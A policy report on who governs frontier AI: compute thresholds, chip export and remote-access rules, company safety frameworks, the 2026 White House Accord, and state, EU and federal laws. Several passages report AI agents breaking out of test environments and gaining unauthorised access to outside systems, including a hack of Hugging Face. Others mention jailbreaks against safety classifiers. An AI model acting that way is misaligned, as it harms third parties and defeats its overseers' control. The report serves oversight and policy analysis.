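# Who Sets the Rules on Computing Power and Safe Release for Frontier AI, and Under What Incentives

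## What the rules cover and who can make them

Rules for frontier AI determine who may build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, what the builders must do before anyone uses them, and what happens when something goes wrong. Both companies and governments make these rules. AI companies publish their own release policies. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, the US Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips, and the European Union has its AI Act. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary safety agreement with the White House. Nearly all of these rules are recent, and some have not yet taken effect.

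### Models, computing power and deployment

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and a developer is a company that trains one, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. Because nobody can measure a model's capability before the model exists, lawmakers have tended to use the amount of computing that goes into it. California's *SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies the term to a broadly trained, adaptable model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train.

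Training is when a developer feeds data through a model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that shape how the model turns an input into an output. The total arithmetic this takes is the model's training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The Californian figure is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A single chip working at a thousand trillion operations a second would need a little over 3,000 years to perform that many, so developers run many thousands of chips side by side. Training compute also includes later work on the same model, such as fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose) and reinforcement learning (training through rewards for good results).

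Inference is the running of a trained model, as when a chatbot writes a reply or an AI agent takes a step in a task. A training run ends, but inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model. Both need the same sort of hardware. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a guide to the newest export rule by the law firm WilmerHale, describes the chips as processors for training and running AI models. A limit on chips therefore affects both training and inference. A threshold in training compute counts only the training, however heavily the developer runs the model afterwards.

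Deployment, in its broad sense, covers public release, release to a few selected customers and use by the developer's own staff. Statutory definitions can be narrower. Under California's SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company could therefore use a model to write its code and run its experiments for months without deploying it under this definition. SB 53 covers internal use separately, requiring developers with annual revenue above $500 million to describe how they manage its risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

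A model can do damage even when no customer is using it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, warned that more incidents are likely like the one in which rogue OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

### Rules on computing power and rules on deployment

Rules on computing power cover who may buy or rent the advanced chips used to build and run models, and who may run a large training job. Rules on deployment cover which tests a developer must carry out, what it must publish, and when it must hold back or withdraw a model.

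The main compute rules in the United States are export controls, which require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or persons. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for applications to export certain chips to China and Macau.

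The rules on renting chips were less clear. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips in the mid-2020s but could apparently rent time on them in data centres elsewhere, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the ranking of top importers. In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions in this way. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

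Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company from a restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The restricted countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo, including China, and a company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing a calculation from TechCrunch, puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the requirement also applies when someone uses the rented capacity to train models for such companies.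 Total processing performance measures how fast a group of chips can work, so it is a different unit from the FLOP threshold in SB 53, which measures how much computation went into one model.

Deployment rules apply later. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it deploys the model, and to tell the state about a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days of discovering it. The act includes no power to block a release. Some bills before Congress would go further by adding evaluations before deployment and ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems. Tam notes in *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the field, that these bills have yet to become law.

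Chip licensing can prevent a company from training a frontier model, but it sets no conditions on what a lawful buyer later releases. A duty to test or publish applies to the model itself, but only once the developer has the hardware and usually the finished model. SB 53 partly combines the two approaches. It uses training compute to determine which models it covers, then regulates developers' conduct without limiting their computing.

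Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed the federal government to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. The "super intelligence" chips in BIS's November announcement are advanced AI chips.

### Who makes the rules

Some rule-makers can override others. SB 53 overrides any rule on developers' management of catastrophic risk that a Californian city or county has adopted since the start of 2025, and federal law can in turn override, or "preempt", SB 53. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt some state laws. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) explains that the draft would displace state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for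 three years, but would leave the states their authority from deployment onwards. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) and Uuk both report that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, so a new majority will soon decide the fate of such bills.

An agency's authority can also be in doubt. BIS used to advise that its export regulations did not cover computing capacity sold as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to such services. WilmerHale reads the November rule as apparently expanding the bureau's authority without the statute BIS had seemed to think it needed.

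Companies also make rules, and a developer usually does so through a safety framework, a published policy that ties stated levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, adds a set of shared commitments. It describes four layers of control: technical monitoring, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* stresses that the whole accord is voluntary.

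Penalties for breaking the rules range from none to prison. Export controls carry the heaviest, and BIS's *Penalties* lists the maximums. These penalties also enforce the checks that chip suppliers must now make on their customers, which Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes. The table is current as of the start of December 2026.

| Rule-maker | Instrument | What follows a breach | Source |
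|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own safety framework; commitments under the White House Accord | No penalty under the Accord; in California, a civil penalty if a large developer breaks its own framework | National Law Review; California Legislature |
| Legislature (US Congress) | Statutes; bills on frontier models are pending | Nothing yet, since the bills are not law | Tam |
| Executive agency (BIS) | Export licences for chips, now extending to remote access | Up to 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation; administrative fines of $374,474 (2025 figure) or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater; loss of export privileges | BIS |
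| US state | California's SB 53, in force since January 2026; New York's RAISE Act from January 2027; annual audits in Illinois from 2028 | In California, up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek | California Legislature; Tam |
| European Union | AI Act and the Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Information requests, then evaluations, removal from the market and fines | Uuk |
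| Chip or cloud supplier | Checks on who its customers are and who owns them | If a data centre withholds the information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use | Katten |
| Auditor | Independent assessment of a developer's controls | Under the Accord, a report to the developer's board committee and no penalty | National Law Review |
| International body | Talks in the G7, G20 and UN; a Technology Stability Board that Canada has proposed | Nothing, since the global pact that the EU seeks does not yet exist | Uuk |

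The rows overlap. A company writes its own safety framework and can make it as strict or as loose as it likes. Once a large developer publishes its framework under SB 53, failing to comply with it violates state law, which the Attorney General enforces. Chip suppliers, by contrast, did not write the export rule but do much of the daily work of applying it.

### Four ideas about incentives

Arguments over who should hold these powers rely on a few ideas about why people with power over a risk might handle it badly.

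Economists call a harm an externality when it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Frontier models could harm many such people. SB 53 deals with risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The act excludes lost share value from that sum, so a collapse in a developer's own share price would not count. The developer's investors already have reason enough to avoid such a collapse.

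Competition can make companies less cautious even when none of them is reckless. If two ferry companies serve the same island and one waits out the fog, it loses passengers to the one that sails. After a few foggy mornings neither waits, though both might have welcomed a rule that kept every boat in harbour. EU officials see the same pressure in AI. In a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, they warn that fierce competition is pushing companies to release powerful models without sufficient safety testing.

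Regulators know less about frontier models than the companies that build them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how California should implement SB 53, observes that frontier companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. This gap also affects regulators' ability to tell which models a law covers. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, and the California Legislature told it to aim for definitions that people outside the company can verify. In Europe, The Future Society and other groups object in an open letter, reported by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute use and test results itself.

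Regulatory capture is the bending of public rules towards the interests of the firms they govern. A town that lets its taxi owners decide how many taxi licences to issue will probably end up with too few taxis. Capture can produce a rule too weak to trouble the industry, or one so burdensome that only the established firms can meet it. It can happen without bribery, because officials who depend on an industry for expertise, and who may work in it before or after their time in government, can come to see its problems as the industry does. Experts in frontier AI do move into both industry and government. Of the contributors Ziosi lists, one has since gone to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to the Californian office that receives incident reports. Such moves show how small the pool of experts is, but do not amount to capture on their own.

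Existing rules differ in who sets the controls and who checks them. Ziosi describes a Californian approach in which companies design their own risk management and public bodies verify their claims. Under the White House Accord, companies set the controls and work with auditors whom no government appoints. Under export controls, the executive branch decides and private suppliers do much of the checking. The parties disagree about who should decide which models are safe enough to release and who may have the computing power to build them. They also disagree about who can be trusted to enforce those decisions when enforcement is costly to a company or inconvenient to a government.

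## The case for letting developers write their own release rules

Developers of frontier models could decide for themselves when a model is safe to release. They would write and publish their own rules and check their own compliance, and the government would encourage them without giving orders. The Trump administration favours this arrangement for the United States. The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have agreed to a version of it, although some of their leaders also want laws.

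### The argument and its holders

A developer knows more about its model than anyone else. It keeps the training records, can test the model months before outsiders see it, and employs the engineers who build the safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers install and how they test them. He adds that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it and how well they can see what is happening inside it. If those choices largely determine the risk, there is some reason to let the people who make them write the rules too. Amodei does not draw that conclusion, and the same essay proposes principles for legislation.

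Developers can also change their rules quickly. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026, six weeks after version 3.3, which Anthropic dates to 26 May. The definitions in SB 53, by comparison, come up for review once a year, and only the Legislature can change them. When a new kind of attack appears, a developer can add a safeguard the same week, though it can also weaken one just as quickly, and competition may tempt it to do so.

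Developers also risk losing customers if their models are unsafe. A bank that lets an AI agent into its computer systems wants to know that the agent will stay where the bank puts it. In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the Accord's aim as giving customers and the American people confidence that the technology works as the companies intend. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said at the White House, "Safety is how trust is earned." This incentive is strongest when a failure hurts paying customers, who can see what went wrong and take their business elsewhere. It is weaker for the externalities described earlier, because people harmed by a biological weapon built with a model's help may never have bought anything from the model's developer.

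The administration also favors this approach because it wants to move faster than China. Business Standard reports that Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown, arguing that the United States must keep its lead. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The idea also has some support abroad. According to MeriTalk, the New Delhi Declaration, from an international AI summit in 2026, stresses "industry-led voluntary measures". The declaration from the first such summit, at Bletchley in Britain in 2023, focused much more on safety.

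Supporters of this view hold it to different degrees. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and that his adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Amodei, who signed the Accord, called it only "a start". Zuckerberg also described it as a start, though he was speaking of what the industry might agree to next. A company that signs the Accord therefore accepts self-regulation for now, but may not think it is sufficient.

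### From promises to thresholds

Today's frameworks grew out of promises companies made to the Biden administration. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, which included security testing of their systems before release. Eight more companies joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024). By then, President Biden had issued an executive order that built on the same commitments.

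Under these promises, a company agreed to test a model but did not have to state in advance which result would stop the release. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, helped fill this gap by promoting what became known as "if-then" policies. If a model turns out to have a particular dangerous ability, the developer must have particular safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic published the first version of its own policy in September 2023.

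In May 2024, at a second international summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, promised to publish frameworks along these lines. Each promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. On paper, this went well beyond the promises of 2023, since a company that kept its word might have to abandon a model it had already paid to train. But the companies chose their own thresholds, and the commitments were still voluntary.

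### How a safety framework works

A developer worried about cyberattacks first describes the harm it fears, such as an attack that shuts down a power grid. It then sets a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do before that harm became a serious prospect. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such thresholds, High and Critical. In the April 2025 edition, a model could reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

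Next, the developer's staff test the model by setting it hacking tasks. They usually give it tools and several attempts, because a test that doesn't draw out the model's best work makes it look safer than it is. The scores alone rarely show how dangerous the model is. If it breaks into nine practice networks out of ten, somebody still has to judge what it could do to a real electricity company with a security team on duty. The developer then decides whether the model has reached the threshold, applies the safeguards for that level, and has a senior executive or committee approve the release.

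OpenAI went through this process in 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. It concluded that the model's cyberattack risk was Critical, the higher of its two levels, and limited access to the model's cyber functions. Most users could therefore use the model without its most dangerous skills. The framework allowed a model at the Critical level to be released under certain conditions, and OpenAI released Astra because it judged that it could meet them. OpenAI had also written the definition of Critical.

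The 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model under its ordinary safeguards, called the ASL-2 Standard, if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far" from the policy's thresholds. If a model had passed a threshold, Anthropic could still deploy it, but had to put the stricter ASL-3 safeguards in place and assess the model again to confirm that it did not need even stricter ones. If the company could not install the ASL-3 safeguards at once, it promised to act promptly to reduce the risk to an "acceptable" level in the meantime. Much depended on how Anthropic itself interpreted "sufficiently far" and "acceptable".

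Safeguards need testing too. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen exchanges between a user and a model, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It also runs "bug bounties", which pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, or ways of getting a request past the classifiers. In February 2026, the company set a goal of building an internal method by 1 January 2027 that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic said it had only moderate confidence of meeting that deadline.

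Anthropic says it met the goal early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes how the company compared an automated system with the bounties it had run against its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. Anthropic marked the goal complete on 6 October and removed it from its list on 19 October. The benchmark depended on hundreds of outside participants, so Anthropic did not fully control it, which makes it better than a purely internal target. But Anthropic still chose the benchmark, ran the comparison and announced the result.

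### How the frameworks differ

Anthropic has moved away from a single scale of safety levels. When it introduced version 3.0 in February, Anthropic (2026) called the policy a voluntary framework and said the rewrite would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. By version 3.4, the policy was organised around a roadmap of safety goals and a series of Risk Reports, and the old levels appeared only in an appendix. The policy includes rules for external review of those reports, covering how to select reviewers, what access they get and what they should examine. Another appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

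The other four developers set different thresholds in their 2025 editions. OpenAI kept its High and Critical levels. An internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, the company's leadership decided, and a board committee oversaw the process. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used "critical capability levels" and covered harmful manipulation of people as well as weapons and cyberattacks. It also left release decisions to its internal governance bodies.

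In its February 2025 framework, Meta began by describing catastrophic scenarios, then asked whether a model would make one of them possible. Meta would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable such a scenario if it could not reduce the risk. If a model would help significantly without uniquely enabling the scenario, Meta would keep it inside the company until it had reduced the risk.

xAI used numbers instead, in its framework of August 2025. One condition for deployment was that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted questions. Anyone can check a figure like that if they have the questions, which makes it less open to interpretation than "sufficiently far". But it measures how often a model refuses, and a model that knows how to make a weapon can pass by declining to explain. If someone later found a way round the refusals, the knowledge would still be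 there.

These differences make the frameworks hard to compare. A model that reached OpenAI's Critical level might or might not reach one of Google's levels, and nobody outside the companies can order them to use the same scale. Every company can also amend its own framework. Anthropic's 2025 edition required the board to approve changes after consulting a trust that helps choose the directors. That is a higher hurdle than a decision by the chief executive, but the decision is still made inside the company.

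### The White House Accord

The Accord is an attempt to give the companies some shared commitments. It came after several of them reported that their models had broken out of tests. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. The text is one page long, with a second page for signatures. Trump signed it with five chief executives (Amodei, Huang, Zuckerberg, Elon Musk of xAI and Sundar Pichai of Google) and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

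The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the wording of the four layers at length. The first layer consists of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. They apply during training as well as deployment, so they should cover models that no customer has used yet. The second layer is an internal team that checks that the controls work and gets problems fixed.

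In the third layer, each company has an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether its controls are "operating as intended". The fourth is an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the internal teams and outside auditors and must ensure that the company fixes what they find. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that it might one day make sense to turn these steps into law, and committed to them whether or not that happens.

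According to Hindustan Times, those who attended the White House meeting but did not sign included Satya Nadella of Microsoft, the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir. Microsoft and Amazon were among the first seven companies to make commitments in 2023. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that the text purports to speak for every company that trains or deploys frontier models. Many more companies deploy these models than train them, and the firm thinks it remains to be seen whether deployers will adopt the Accord.

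The original text had no deadlines, no common test for models and no penalty for a company that ignored it. NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps On Frontier Responsibilities* (2026) adds that the text does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. The text also has no capability thresholds, and none of its four layers requires a company to hold back a dangerous model. Each signatory still relies on its own framework for release decisions.

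The White House has since provided the dates. On 3 December, members of its AI task force met representatives of the companies, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, gives the same dates for the auditors and the committees.

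This makes the Accord easier to check, since by February anyone can ask a signatory for the name of its auditor. But the order of the dates is a little odd, because a company could hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to apply.

### A judge in its own cause

A developer that tests its own model before selling it is judging its own case, which people have long distrusted. The company loses money if the model fails the test, so even honest staff may interpret an ambiguous result as a pass.

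Defenders of self-regulation can reply that the Accord's outer two layers exist for this reason. The auditors would be people who did not build the model, and the board committee would receive bad news without going through executives who have a launch date to meet. The committee could do real good. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI had the knowledge that supporters of self-regulation value but did not act on it. A committee of directors with its own line to the safety team might have heard the warnings. But directors answer to shareholders, who also bear the cost of a delay.

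The auditors are a weaker answer as the Accord stands. Investors rely on financial audits even though companies pay for them, but financial auditors work to standards their clients did not write, and a regulator can punish them for a careless audit. Under the Accord, the companies themselves will agree on the standards. An auditor could truthfully report that every control was operating as intended, even if the controls were too weak. To answer the objection fully, the auditor would also have to judge whether the controls were strong enough for the model, and someone would have to heed a finding that they were not.

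The companies might write demanding standards together, as they have promised to try. Crowell & Moring warn that this could break antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing on how to run their businesses. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow the pace of AI development. Industry-wide self-regulation may therefore need government help, at least a clear statement of what the companies can lawfully agree on.

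## The case for binding law on transparency, audits and incident reports

Governments could also make the companies' precautions compulsory. Supporters want a law requiring every frontier developer to publish how it manages severe risks, let outsiders check its work and report serious incidents to the state. The law would determine how much developers must disclose about the risks but leave them to decide when to release a model.

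### Why supporters want a law

Unhappy customers can put pressure on a developer by leaving, but outsiders harmed by its model can't. A developer that thinks only of its customers will probably spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders, and a law can make it spend more.

A statute is also harder to escape than a safety framework, which a developer can loosen on its own. The developer would have to persuade a legislature to change the law, or break it and risk a penalty.

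A legal duty that applies to every developer may also protect careful companies from their competitors. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, it argued that without compulsory disclosure, developers would face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. This argument holds only for the precautions the law requires. If every developer must publish its test results, none loses customers by publishing. But a developer that spends two more months fixing what the tests found can still lose customers to a rival that publishes similar results and releases its model anyway.

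Some of the companies that these laws bind now support them. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed New York's law when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and both also asked for federal legislation. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said that large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

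The idea also has support in both parties. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) gives the sponsors' reasons for backing a federal bill. Erin Houchin, a Republican, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and said such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors". Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill an imperfect first step.

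Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, wants AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He withdrew his bill earlier in 2026 but plans to bring it back, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also called for mandatory incident reports and liability rules.

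### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Most of them must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. They must also publish a summary of their training data. These duties began in August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to meet them for models that were on the market before then.

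The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition. It must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

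The Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all three that summer, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it refused to sign any of the chapters, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

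The safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. A developer that signs it must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and go ahead with a model only if the risks are within that level. It must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model and, in most cases, bring in independent evaluators. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

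### California, New York and Illinois

Most of the duties in California's SB 53 apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a safety framework and review it every year. The framework has to explain how the company sets capability thresholds, decides whether its safeguards are good enough, uses outside assessors and protects its model weights. The company can weaken its framework, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The act also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

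The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further than SB 53. It would have prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul signed the act after legislators agreed to amendments that removed this prohibition and made the law much more like SB 53. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. New York still requires faster incident reporting than California, giving developers 72 hours instead of 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

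Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent third-party audits starting in 2028. IAPP's *A view from DC* identifies these audits as the main feature that distinguishes SB 315 from the Californian and New York laws. Without an audit, a state has to rely largely on a developer's own account of whether it followed its framework, unless an employee comes forward or something goes visibly wrong.

Two California bills deal with auditors. In its 2025 form, AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before doing any audit mandated by state law, and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. SB 813 began as a plan for the state to designate private bodies that could certify developers. Certification would have given developers some protection in lawsuits, and so a reason to seek a check that no law required, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

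The table compares the rules of the EU, California and New York with those in the federal bill, as of early December 2026.

| Law | Developers covered | What they must publish | Deadline for reporting incidents | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Summary of training data; under the Code, also summaries of safety documents where needed | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
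| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Report on each new model; safety framework if large | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Report on each new model; safety framework | 72 hours | State Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |
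| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Above 10^26 operations, in three tiers by revenue and spending | Report on each new model; framework and audit reports in the upper tiers | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | US Attorney General; state attorneys general who opt in | $1 million per violation per day for most duties | Frameworks and audits one year after enactment |

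### The federal FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. It came from their June draft, which they split into 11 bills. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four more sponsors, two from each party, and shows that the bill went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers and measures their revenue and spending over the previous three years. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". It is a "large" one if it has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and a "very large" one if it has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it. Because the tiers depend partly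 on spending, a well-funded laboratory with few customers could fall into the middle tier even if its revenue were far below California's $500 million threshold.

Every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report would cover the model's intended uses, any restrictions on it, and the results of any assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers could remove trade secrets and security details from the public version, but would have to explain the omissions and give the government the full text.

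They would also have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The bill defines such incidents more broadly than California's SB 53, which counts theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model only if it leads to death or injury. The FRONTIER Act omits this condition, so a loss of control could be reportable even if nobody was hurt. However, the bill does not define "loss of control", and developers may disagree about whether it includes an AI agent operating outside its test environment for ten minutes.

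Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. They would also register with the Commerce Department and send it a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Once a year, an outside auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework. The auditor and the company could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The company would have 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

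Very large developers would also have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). Unlike the annual auditor, who checks whether a company followed its plan, the IVO would judge whether the plan is good enough. It would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the government and the company at the same time so that the company could not soften them first. The company would have 14 days to say how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would then have a week to judge whether the proposed fixes were adequate. If new information overturned an earlier finding, the IVO would have seven days to say so.

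According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the benchmark for these assessments is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits but sees a 1% chance that it will cause $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. But the benefits might go mostly to the developer and its customers while the damage falls on other people, so the test could allow the externality that supporters of regulation want to prevent.

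IVOs would have some reason to be strict, because the government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard. The IVO would keep its licence only if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that championed this system, argues that a competitive market of verifiers can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules. But the developer chooses its IVO, so a strict one could lose clients. The bill also protects licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, so the main threat they face is losing their licence.

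Trahan is now rewriting the bill. On 19 November she released an outline under which stronger state laws would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would also widen the duty to report incidents. Developers would face new audits and disclosure rules on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. As of 29 November, Trahan had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

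### One developer under each law

Alder, a hypothetical Californian company, has annual revenue of $600 million and has trained a model using 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It sells access to the model in Europe and across the United States.

The EU's rules apply to Alder regardless of its revenue. Its model is 20 times over the threshold for systemic risk, so Alder must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The maximum fine would be 3% of its turnover, which is about $18 million or 11 days' revenue, unless €15 million was worth more at the time.

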